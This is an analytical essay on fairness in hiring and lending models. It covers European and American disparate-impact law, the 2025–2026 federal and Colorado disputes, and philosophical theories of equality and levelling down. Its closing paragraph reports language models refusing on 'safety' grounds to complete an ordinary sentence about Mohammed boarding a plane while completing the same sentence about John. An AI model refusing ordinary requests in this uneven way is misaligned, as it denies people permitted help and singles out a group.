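In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that allowed only people with two years in a job to claim unfair dismissal. At the time, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The judges thought this gap did not look considerable, but added that a smaller one might count as evidence of sex discrimination if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap did count, but accepted the government's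 justification for the rule.

Judges sometimes need little statistical evidence to assess discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at under two metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice considered the practice's offensive and stigmatising character, which selection rates don't measure.

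In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed European discrimination cases and found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage, how large it must be and what evidence can prove it. A programmer building EU non-discrimination law into a model would have to settle all of these questions in advance, and the case law offers no consistent answers to copy. They also think this flexibility is worth keeping, because the choices are political and belong with courts and legislatures.

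They also see a weakness in the European approach, which relies heavily on people noticing that something is wrong. A job applicant who never sees an advertisement, or who gets a routine rejection from software, has no sign of a problem. They therefore want companies to publish a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for judges to interpret. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant way. In the lending example, group B makes up 67% of those refused and 25% of those approved, but the disparity disappears among people with the same score. A judge must decide whether a company may make that second comparison.

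The difference from America is partly one of style, since American judges don't treat 0.8 as decisive either. But American employers can check their results against that number before anyone sues, so they have less reason than European employers to ask a lawyer.

European companies can also find it harder to get the data. Data-protection law generally forbids them to process information about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, which they may need to find out whether a model disadvantages a minority. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most software for hiring and credit scoring. These providers may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have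 corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to firms that use high-risk systems and to AI that is not high-risk. Sex is not among the specially protected kinds of data, so the software company would not need the exception to check its treatment of women. The exception also does not specify how large a gap between groups a company may leave.

### Federal orders and Colorado's law

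In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. According to a later Justice Department summary, the order's objection is that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money.

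The dispute reached AI directly on 11 December 2025, when the president signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. (A separate order on "woke AI" concerns the language models that federal agencies buy.) Order 14365 singled out a 2024 Colorado statute, SB 24-205, as an attempt to "embed ideological bias within models". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the statute did not expressly require this. It required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". That term covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment.

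On 9 April 2026, before the law had taken effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. According to HR Dive (2026), the company argued that the law was too vague, burdened trade between states, and violated the First Amendment by compelling developers to adopt the state's opinions. It also objected that the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted the use of AI to make a pool of applicants or customers more diverse or to redress historical discrimination.

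The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April and made the exemption central to its argument. It argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways, by making companies prevent unintentional disparities and by exempting discrimination that served "diversity". The second argument is stronger, because a company could have read the exemption as permission to favour applicants by race, although no state law can authorise what Title VII forbids.

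A Justice Department official also said that laws like Colorado's force AI models "to produce false results". Some remedies would do this, but a law against unjustified disparities does not have to require them. If the software company raised an inexperienced woman's score from 40% to 70% to close the gap, the new score would be false. The company could instead leave the score at 40% and give low scorers a programming test, or choose whichever of two equally accurate models produces the smaller gap.

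No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, had called the law "problematic", and he agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend enforcement. A magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) explains that the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI will file only once the state has finished writing detailed rules. Accounts of the suspension's scope differ. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, while Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce the law at all in the meantime.

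Colorado's legislators then replaced the law with SB 26-189. The bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The table compares the main duties.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
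| Run a risk-management programme and assess impacts every year | Yes | No |
| Report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people that software is involved in a decision about them | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the software's role after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Offer review by a human | Yes | Yes, in some cases |

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, notes that the change may leave xAI with little basis for a lawsuit. Under the new statute, a woman rejected by the software company will learn that a model had a part in the decision and can ask a person to review it. But she and the reviewer may not learn that the model rejects 70% of women and 40% of men, because the company no longer has to assess the model's impact. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, but someone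 has to suspect a disparity before using them.

The federal campaign continued after the replacement. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, invited comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law could override state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) still gave Colorado's AI Act as its example. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), a civil-rights group, replied in its comment that such state laws cover fields in which the law has long prohibited the same discrimination by humans.

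SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state had scheduled a hearing on the law's rules for 26 October 2026, with enforcement still suspended. In November voters chose a new attorney general, Jena Griswold, who will inherit the lawsuit.

### The June 2026 memo

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional in all hiring, with or without software. The Office would keep disparate impact only to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination, and it reinterpreted all three steps of the test to fit that purpose.

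At the first step, workers must prove that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. At the second, the employer only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. At the third, the alternative must work as well as the practice without costing more. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

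The software company would face little legal risk under this version, because experience is plainly relevant to programming. The women could argue that a $55,000 test would pay for itself by finding some of the 440 good engineers whom the model rejects, but such a debatable claim would no longer be enough. A company could still be held liable if its model was found to penalise applicants for something with no plausible connection to the job.

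The memo is in tension with *Griggs*. The Office now presumes that requirements for a high-school education and a general aptitude test are job-related, but the Supreme Court rejected two very similar requirements in 1971. The Office responds that intentional discrimination was a serious possibility in that case, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are suspicious, but the Court accepted the finding that there was no discriminatory intent and still ruled against the company.

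### What equality forbids

The Office's best argument concerns people like the white firefighters in New Haven. Each had earned a result under rules that applied to everyone, and lost it because of the race of those who did well. On this view, equality protects individuals, and a better balance between groups cannot make up for their loss. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so if a disparity alone forces an employer to justify itself, almost everything an employer does is suspect. The employer's safest response is to make results match across groups. A government that may not discriminate by race should not be able to push employers to do so. Software arguably strengthens the argument, because a vendor can equalise selection rates by changing a few lines of code.

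The other side holds that equality also forbids excluding people without good reason, even unintentionally. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson deny that Title VII demands racial proportionality (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). An employer wins its case if it can justify the requirement that causes a large disparity. If it can't, it can drop the requirement for everyone, which involves no racial preference. If only intent mattered, a company could keep using a pointless test that excluded most black applicants, as long as it bore them no ill will. A company that bought a model and doesn't know why it rejects people would easily meet that standard.

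In a statement summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a group of former EEOC leaders also argues that Title VII covers the effects of employment practices, because its text has since 1964 prohibited those that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decisions, and object that the Office relies heavily on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. The Office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited liability under the Voting Rights Act to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. That decision makes the justices more likely to accept the Office's reading of Title VII, but it concerned electoral districts, and they have not yet applied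 it to jobs.

This disagreement is partly about facts. The Office assumes that employers respond to the threat of liability with quotas, while Kim and Johnson expect employers to remove bad requirements. Kim and Johnson are right that the Office cites court cases rather than data on how employers behave, but they too would need data to show that quotas are rare.

The remaining dispute is whether it is discriminatory to choose a neutral rule because it has a smaller disparity. If it is, an employer can hardly comply with *Griggs* on purpose, since that would mean dropping a requirement because it excludes black applicants. If it isn't, an employer may look for the least exclusionary of several equally good models. The Office's complaint about New Haven doesn't settle this, because the city cancelled results that particular people had already earned, whereas nobody has earned a score from a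 model that the employer hasn't yet chosen.

### After the memo

An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides federal agencies but does not change the statute or bind the courts. On 30 June 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. The Office had criticised this guidance partly because it encouraged employers to consider the effects of discrimination by others, as Hellman's principle against compounding injustice would also do. In October the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The EEOC also intends to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, according to the law firm Ogletree (2026).

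The attorneys general of 14 states responded in September 2026 with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They describe liability for unjustified disparities as longstanding and constitutional, and say that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite an act of Congress or a state's own civil-rights law. They agree with the Office that such liability can "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination, but they also want it to remove unjustified barriers that nobody intended. Colorado is not among the 14. An employer who recruits nationally may now find that a state agency still asks for its selection rates even though a federal agency no longer does.

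Private lawsuits also continue. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, saying that its software had shut him out of more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that if employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday's software, Workday could be liable as their agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and the rulings did not decide whether they do. Even if courts adopted the June memo in full, it would not cover the age claim, because the Office expressly deferred the question of age discrimination, which comes under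 a different statute.

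## Equity as a fair distribution: opportunity, luck and priority

A company that persuades a court that its hiring model is justified can still interview men at twice the rate of women. People who call for equity usually also want the company, or somebody else, to take account of the unequal circumstances the applicants started from.

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, divides any principle for sharing things out into a measure, which is the kind of benefit that counts, and a rule for distributing it. This distinction helps to explain the cartoon of the children at the fence, where "equal boxes" and "equal views" apply the same rule to different measures. Computer scientists often merge the measure and the rule into a single "fairness metric", which makes it easy to take either for granted.

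### What to distribute

Binns lists three main candidates for the measure. Welfare is pleasure or the satisfaction of people's preferences. Resources are things people can use, such as money. Capabilities are what people are actually able to do. The philosopher John Rawls defended a broad list of resources that includes rights, liberties and opportunities as well as income and wealth. In a 1979 lecture, the economist Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same resources.

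The blind applicant who got the same 40 minutes as everyone else is an example of this. Lundgard argues that measures in machine learning resemble Rawls's resources, and so can disadvantage disabled people in the way Sen described. To equalise capabilities, the employer would have to know what each applicant can do in 40 minutes. Test scores don't show this, and some applicants would rather not discuss it. Lundgard recommends a democratic process in which the people affected help to choose the measure. One practical advantage of resources is that a regulator can count them.

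A lender that cared about its applicants' welfare would need to know how its decisions affect them. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) suggest that it ask the applicants' representatives to assign a number to each possible outcome. In their example, a loan that the borrower repays is worth +10 to her. A loan she can't repay is worth −5, because she ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow again. A refusal is worth only −1 to someone who would have repaid, since she can apply elsewhere, and 0 to someone who would have defaulted.

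With these numbers, approval makes a repayer 11 points better off and a defaulter 5 points worse off. A loan therefore benefits applicants on average only if their chance of repaying is above 5/16, or about 31%. Low scorers in the lending example have a 20% chance, so by this measure approving them would do them more harm than good.

### Formal and fair opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity means that anyone may apply and the best-qualified applicant succeeds, whatever her background. It is the easiest conception to implement. An employer trains one model on qualities relevant to the job, leaves out sex and race, and uses the same cutoff for everyone. The employer would still have no record of how rejected applicants would have performed. The software company's experience rule roughly satisfies formal equality of opportunity, unless experience counts as a proxy for sex.

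In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that formal equality of opportunity is not enough. He argued for what he called fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. If anyone may sit an exam but only rich children go to good schools, a society has formal but not fair equality of opportunity.

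An employer that wanted to hire on Rawls's principle would have to estimate how well each applicant would have done with a different upbringing. No database contains this information, and a test taken at 22 measures talent and schooling together. Rawls meant his principle for a society's main institutions, so the employer could reasonably argue that schools and governments bear most of the responsibility. It could still help, for example by offering paid training to people who show promise but have no experience.

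### Luck and effort

Rawls's principle of opportunity corrects for class but not for talent, which people don't choose either. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) follows this line of thought step by step. If food fell from the sky onto some people's land and not others', the lucky ones would have done nothing to deserve it. The same is true of people who farm no harder than others but have more fertile soil, and of people born with more talent. Many people think that differences in effort justify inequality, but the ability to make an effort may also be inborn. If it is, only differences in people's choices are left to justify inequality.

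Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that come from people's choices but object to those that come from bad luck. Binns points out that they would criticise COMPAS even if its scores were unrelated to race, because it uses facts that defendants did not choose, such as crime in their family or neighbourhood.

The economist John Roemer devised a way to apply luck egalitarianism without settling how free anyone's choices are. It has four steps:

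1. List the circumstances for which society does not hold people responsible, such as their parents' education.
2. Sort people with the same circumstances into "types".
3. Rank the members of each type by how much they did, for example by years of study.
4. Treat people with the same rank in different types as having tried equally hard, and choose the policy that brings their results as close together as possible by raising whoever is worst off at each rank.

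Roemer compares people's ranks within each type because a type's average effort is a circumstance. If children whose parents left school early study less because nobody around them studies, a child who studies more than 90% of them has made an unusual effort, even if she studies less than the typical child of a professor.

Suppose the software company treats sex as the only circumstance and keeps its total of 900 interviews. It would interview the most experienced 45% of each sex, or 450 men and 450 women. If its scores of 70% and 40% remain accurate for the people it selects, 585 of the 900 would do well in the job, compared with 630 under the present rule. The company would turn away 150 men with at least five years' experience and interview 150 women with less. In the United States, it would also break the ban on separate cutoffs by sex.

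Sex is a crude guide to circumstances. The daughter of two engineers would benefit from this rule, while a man from an underfunded school would not. The company could ask about parents, schools and childhood homes, but it would struggle to check the answers. Each new question also divides applicants into smaller types, until a person's rank within her type means very little. Roemer left society to decide politically which circumstances count, so his method doesn't settle the dispute about what people are responsible for.

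Choice causes difficulties too. Some women in the hiring example have less experience because they stopped work to look after children. A simple luck egalitarian would not compensate them, because they chose to stop. Binns explains that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson considers this a serious flaw, because it leaves people who care for dependants vulnerable. One reply is that people who accept a disadvantage for an important social purpose may deserve compensation even though they chose it.

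### A narrower "equality of opportunity"

In machine learning, "equality of opportunity" usually means the criterion that Hardt and colleagues called equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. This criterion is much narrower than the ideals of Rawls and Roemer, because it doesn't depend on how people became able to repay a loan or do well in a job.

If the software company found a perfect programming test, it could interview all 580 men and all 490 women who would do well, and both true positive rates would be 100%. But a girl whose teacher steered her away from computing would be no better off, because she never applied and so would not appear in the company's data.

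*Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) treats the criterion as a form of desert based solely on whether people are actually qualified. It also describes a libertarian alternative, under which a model need not reduce existing inequalities but must not enlarge them. This alternative allows a gap in error rates no larger than the difference in base rates. The lending example fails even this lenient test, because the false negative rates differ by 36 percentage points and the base rates by only 24.

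Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, point out that when a bank uses equal true positive rates as its test of fairness between men and women, it assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone and that only people who would repay have a claim to one. The bank also ignores what happens to those who default, and assumes that equal rates are fair even if both groups end up worse off.

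### Levelling down

That last assumption matters in the lending example, where the true positive rates are 85.7% in group A and 50% in group B. The lender can equalise them at 50% by approving only 350 of A's 600 high scorers. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it denies loans to 200 people in A who would have repaid them and benefits nobody in B.

Alternatively, the lender can raise B's rate to 85.7%. To find another 114 people who would repay, it would have to lend to about 571 of B's low scorers, of whom about 457 would default.

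A program that equalises the rates with the smallest loss of accuracy will level down, closing the whole gap by lowering A's rate. Lowering A's rate by one percentage point means refusing seven high scorers, which adds about four mistakes on balance. Raising B's rate by one point means approving 16 low scorers, which adds about ten.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that this is a general problem. Most of the field defines fairness as reducing the gap between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible, and this definition permits a program to harm one group without helping another. They accept that levelling down may sometimes be justified, but find that researchers rarely measure or report what would be needed to justify it. For example, a hospital that uses a model to detect cancer should want to know whether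 the model has equalised detection rates by missing more tumours in one group.

Levelling down also happens outside simulations. Under a settlement with the Justice Department, Meta changed its delivery of ads for opportunities such as housing so that the people who saw an ad better matched the advertiser's chosen audience by sex and estimated race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads. The system reduced the mismatch but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement's measures did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

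Some newer methods have built-in safeguards. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) notes that fairness software often produces models that could do better for one group without harming any other, and it searches only among models that can't be improved in this way. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) measures how much in a set of decisions people have reason to object to, and does not allow that amount to rise in any group. These safeguards are sensible, but they can't create options that the data do not allow. In the lending example, no cutoff gives B the same true positive rate as A without either refusing good borrowers in A or making hundreds of bad loans in B.

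### Is there anything good about it?

Philosophers raised the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism long before anyone applied it to software. Parfit directed it at people who think inequality is bad in itself, whom he called telic egalitarians. If they are right, removing an inequality is always an improvement in one way. Blinding everyone who can see would therefore be better in one way than leaving some people sighted and others blind, even though it would help nobody. Parfit thought many people would find this impossible to believe.

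Telic egalitarians can reply that they also care about other things, and that blinding people would be far worse overall. Parfit anticipated this reply and objected that nothing about levelling down would be good. Parfit (2012) maintained that a theory is implausible if it gives the wrong reasons, even when its overall verdicts are right.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that levelling down is good in one respect, because it removes the unfairness of some people being worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. He thinks the objection depends on a principle he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody, and he gives reasons to doubt it. For example, if cruel people ended up happier than kind ones, many would think this bad because it is undeserved, even if nobody would be better off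 in a world without it.

Another reply is that inequality matters because of how it came about. Parfit called those who hold this view deontic egalitarians, and they can avoid his objection. They can say that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be made better off, but no claim that others be made worse off. If a lender's own past refusals left B with poor credit histories, it may owe B's applicants something, but taking loans away from A would not meet that obligation. The lender's table of scores and repayments would not show whether its refusals had caused those poor histories.

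Levelling down can also have good effects. If A's borrowers use their loans to outbid B's members for houses, lending less to A may help B. A temporary cut might push a company to improve a model that works badly for one group. Parfit's objection doesn't apply in these cases because somebody eventually gains, but the company should have evidence of that gain.

Temkin and Parfit disagree about whether equal misery has any value, but neither would tell the lender to refuse 200 good borrowers just to equalise two percentages. A program that must equalise the rates whatever the consequences is more strictly egalitarian than Temkin, who insists that equality is "not all that matters".

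### The worst off, and having enough

Parfit suggested that many people who call themselves egalitarians actually hold what he called the Priority View, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain have trouble breathing, and they would have the same trouble if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a poor person's need is urgent whether or not anyone is rich. On this view there is nothing good about levelling down, because it benefits nobody.

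Sufficiency is a different rule, which requires that everyone have enough. Inequalities above that level do not matter.

Baumann and colleagues turn these ideas into formulas. Write U for a group's average benefit from the lender's decisions. The rules are:

- Equality requires U to be the same in both groups.
- Maximin, which Rawls made famous, picks the decisions that give the worse-off group the highest possible U.
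- Priority picks the decisions with the highest total of k × (U of the worse-off group) + (U of the better-off group), where k is greater than 1.
- Sufficiency requires U to be at least some minimum, t, in each group.

The table applies them to the lending example, using the benefits and harms that Hertweck and colleagues assigned to each outcome and setting k at 2.

| Decision | U in A | U in B | Priority total |
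|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all high scorers | 4.12 | 1.24 | 6.60 |
| Approve only 350 high scorers in A | 2.17 | 1.24 | 4.65 |
| Approve only 231 high scorers in A | 1.24 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
| Also approve 571 low scorers in B | 4.12 | 0.21 | 4.54 |

Only the third row satisfies equality, and it levels A down even further than equal true positive rates do. The first three rows tie under maximin because B gets 1.24 in each, so ruling out levelling down requires a tie-breaker. The present rule ranks highest under priority. The first three rows satisfy sufficiency if the minimum is 1, but no row does if it is 2.

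No cutoff can give B more than 1.24 with these scores and loan terms. But if, for instance, gentler repayment terms reduced the harm of default from 5 to 2, a loan would benefit low scorers on average. The lender or a government would have to bear the cost of their defaults.

The formulas also differ from Parfit's view because they compare group averages, while he was concerned with individuals. They therefore give a rich member of B priority over a poor member of A. Parfit was also concerned with how well people's lives go, while Hertweck and colleagues count only what people gain or lose from the decision itself. Millionaires who gain little from a small loan could then count as the worse-off group. A lender that wanted to follow Parfit would need to know each applicant's wealth, health and family situation, and how much a loan would improve her life, but it usually knows only part of her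 wealth.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell favour something close to sufficiency. They propose minimum rate constraints, which require a model to reach an acceptable level of performance for every group. This suits medical screening, where missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary second test. It works less well for the lender, which would have to approve 320 low scorers to reach a true positive rate of 70% in B, and 256 of them would default. Someone must also decide what level is acceptable, which can't be determined from a lender's records of income and repayment.

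### Different cutoffs for different groups

A lender or employer that wants to build equity into a model often starts with a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group. Whether this helps depends on what approval does for the people just below the old cutoff. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug whose side effects are more common among minority patients. A patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life in a year with untreated cancer and 0.8 in a year with the side effects, so the drug is worth taking only if the chance of avoiding them is above 50%. If a hospital already using that cutoff lowered it for minority patients and raised it for others to treat equal shares of the two groups, it would make both groups worse off.

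In lending, the case for a lower cutoff for one group is stronger when refusal harms that group more. The figure of −1 for refusing a good borrower applies only if she can get a loan elsewhere. If no other bank will lend to B's members and the figure falls below −10, a loan benefits even low scorers on average. But her lack of alternatives justifies the lower cutoff, rather than her membership of B. A lender that knew who had been refused elsewhere could use that information directly, and would also help people in A who had been refused.

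Hertweck and colleagues tried separate cutoffs for men and women on a German credit dataset. Among people who would repay, the most profitable rule gave women less benefit than men. Several other rules gave both sexes a high benefit and still made money, but most of the rules with the best trade-offs between fairness and profit would have lost money. The fairness score counted only people who would repay, so it left out the harm to defaulters. Including that harm would have made the most generous rules look less fair.

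Separate cutoffs can also appear without anyone choosing them. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) gives an example in which a training method produces different cutoffs for different groups even though it has no access to the protected characteristic. A company that deletes the column for sex from its training data therefore can't assume it applies the same standard to everyone.

### Different goods, different rules

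All these theories look for one rule for distributing many kinds of benefit. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that no such rule exists, because the fair way to distribute something depends on what it means to the people who share it. Binns gives the example that most people accept that an employer may test job applicants but object to a test for voters, even if everyone has an equal chance to take it, because votes should not depend on talent or effort. Binns suggests that equal true positive rates may suit hiring, while airport security may call for checking every group at the same rate, so that no group feels singled out.

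Walzer was especially worried about people who turn success in one sphere into power in another, as when the rich buy political office. Prediction makes a similar transfer easy, though often of failure rather than success. If an employer screens applicants by their credit history, someone can be turned down for a job because she missed a loan payment, which may then make it harder for her to pay off the loan.

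A decision does not always clearly belong to one sphere. A mortgage is a commercial product, so a bank may think it should go to whoever is most likely to repay. But many families need a mortgage to get a home, and other people think access to housing should depend on need. Walzer would look to a community's shared understanding of the good being distributed, but the bank and its applicants may belong to the same community and still disagree.

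## Equality as a relation between citizens

The bank and its applicants agree that their dispute is about who should get a mortgage, but some complaints about predictive models are not mainly about who gets what.

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. Of its claimants, 1,000 belong to the ethnic majority and 1,000 to a minority, and 50 in each group are cheating. The model flags 40 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest claimants in each group. Because the base rates are equal, it can satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. But to supply the model with data, the office requires all claimants to let it monitor their bank accounts, and inspectors may visit anyone flagged without giving a reason. Wealthier people who cheat on their taxes face nothing similar. They don't claim benefits, so they aren't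 in the data, and comparing the two groups of claimants won't reveal that only poor people live under surveillance.

Relational egalitarians object to making people answer to inspectors who owe nobody an explanation, however many people are monitored. Someone who thinks of equality as fair shares can correctly reply that privacy is a good like any other and that the rich have more of it. But the government could then restore equality by monitoring everybody's bank account, which would make the whole population answer to such inspectors.

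### What equality is for

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) complained that egalitarian philosophers were debating whether to compensate people for being gloomy or having expensive hobbies, while egalitarian movements were fighting hierarchies in which people of higher rank could exclude, exploit and humiliate people of lower rank. For Anderson, the point of equality is to end such oppression and create a community whose members stand as equals. Two people stand as equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept.

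This is one reason she rejects luck egalitarianism. A state that compensates people for lacking talent has to treat them as inferior, which expresses pity rather than respect. If it helps only the blameless, it has to pry into whether each person is to blame. In her view, nobody should have to "grovel or demean themselves" to claim their share.

Distribution still matters to Anderson, because people need certain things to stand as equals. These include food, shelter, medical care, education, a free choice of occupation and the ability to appear in public without shame. In her view, citizens owe one another access to these throughout life, even after bad decisions. The obligation doesn't cover card lessons, for example, because being bad at cards doesn't make someone an inferior citizen.

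*What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) describes three kinds of hierarchy that Anderson distinguished in later work, and the welfare office could create all of them. Its inspectors have power over claimants without being accountable to them, which is domination. Its managers may give little weight to claimants' privacy when they design the system, which would lower claimants' standing. Claimants also lose esteem if the public comes to see them as probable cheats. Anderson's view counts against unexplained visits, though it doesn't rule out checking for fraud.

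### Injustice without a wrongdoer

In such a story, there may be no one who acted wrongly. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) describes Sandy, a single mother of two whose landlord sells her building to a developer. Flats near her job in a suburban shopping centre are too expensive, and the waiting list for a housing subsidy is about two years. She uses her savings for a down payment on a car so that she can live further out, and finds a small flat 45 minutes' drive from work. But the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she can't pay, and she may become homeless. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) notes that everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently.

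Young calls this a structural injustice, a harm that arises when many people act within accepted rules and together leave others with few and poor options. Anyone who understood the city's property market could have predicted the shortage of cheap housing, so it was not bad luck like being struck by lightning. Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains that her wider aim was to challenge the idea that justice is only about distributing goods fairly.

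Software can contribute to such a process even when it has no defect. Suppose landlords use a calibrated score to predict who will pay the rent. Sandy has no savings left, so she gets a low score, and an audit would find nothing wrong with it. Kong discusses a study of Uber drivers that attributed women's lower earnings to experience, speed and location and concluded that neither the algorithm nor customers were discriminating. But women may have less experience because harassment drives them off the platform, and may avoid lucrative areas because they feel unsafe there. Those burdens lower their pay even when the pay formula treats all drivers alike.

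If nobody did anything wrong, it is unclear who should fix an injustice. Young would still blame landlords who discriminate or let their buildings decay. But she thinks everyone who takes part in the process that produces the housing shortage shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, whether or not they are to blame. This seems to make nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replies that people can set priorities by considering their connection to an injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest in change. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* objects that taking part does not by itself create responsibility, but that prolonging an injustice, benefiting from it or being able to remedy it can. On either account, a company that screens tenants for a whole city has more responsibility than one person who rents a flat there.

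### Harms of representation

Kong agrees with Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that unfair models are wrong because they sustain structural discrimination, but disagrees with them that equal opportunity is the remedy. They describe three versions of it. The narrow and broad ones resemble formal equality of opportunity and Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. On the middle one, which they favour, decision makers discount differences in qualifications that past injustice produced. Kong objects that all three concern only how society distributes benefits and burdens. They cover allocative harms, such as a lost job or loan, but not representational harms, in which a system reinforces the lower status of a group. Kong discusses four kinds:

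- Stereotyping: translation software turned gender-neutral Turkish sentences into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse".
- Demeaning: image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas.
- Erasing: people who searched for "lesbian wedding" got mostly heterosexual weddings.
- Reifying, or treating a social category as a fixed fact of nature: airport body scanners make staff choose "male" or "female", and often trigger a search of non-binary passengers whichever they choose.

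The arrest-record results that Latanya Sweeney found for black-sounding names are also relevant to equality between citizens. *A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022) cites Safiya Noble's evidence that Google's rankings often repeat and deepen users' racial and gender prejudices.

Kong argues that even an accurate stereotype can keep a hierarchy in place, for example by discouraging girls from aiming to become chief executives. This is a reply to a search company that might say it only reflects the world, since most chief executives are men.

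### Can respect be shared out?

A distributive egalitarian could treat insults as burdens and respect as a benefit, and distribute both equally. Rawls included the social bases of self-respect among the goods a just society distributes. Developers often do something similar when they adjust an image generator to show as many women as men in each occupation. In Kong's examples of this going wrong, Google's Gemini produced an Asian Nazi soldier and a black woman as pope. Removing offensive content can also backfire. Language models refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but when the name was John, they completed it with a flight to Hawaii.

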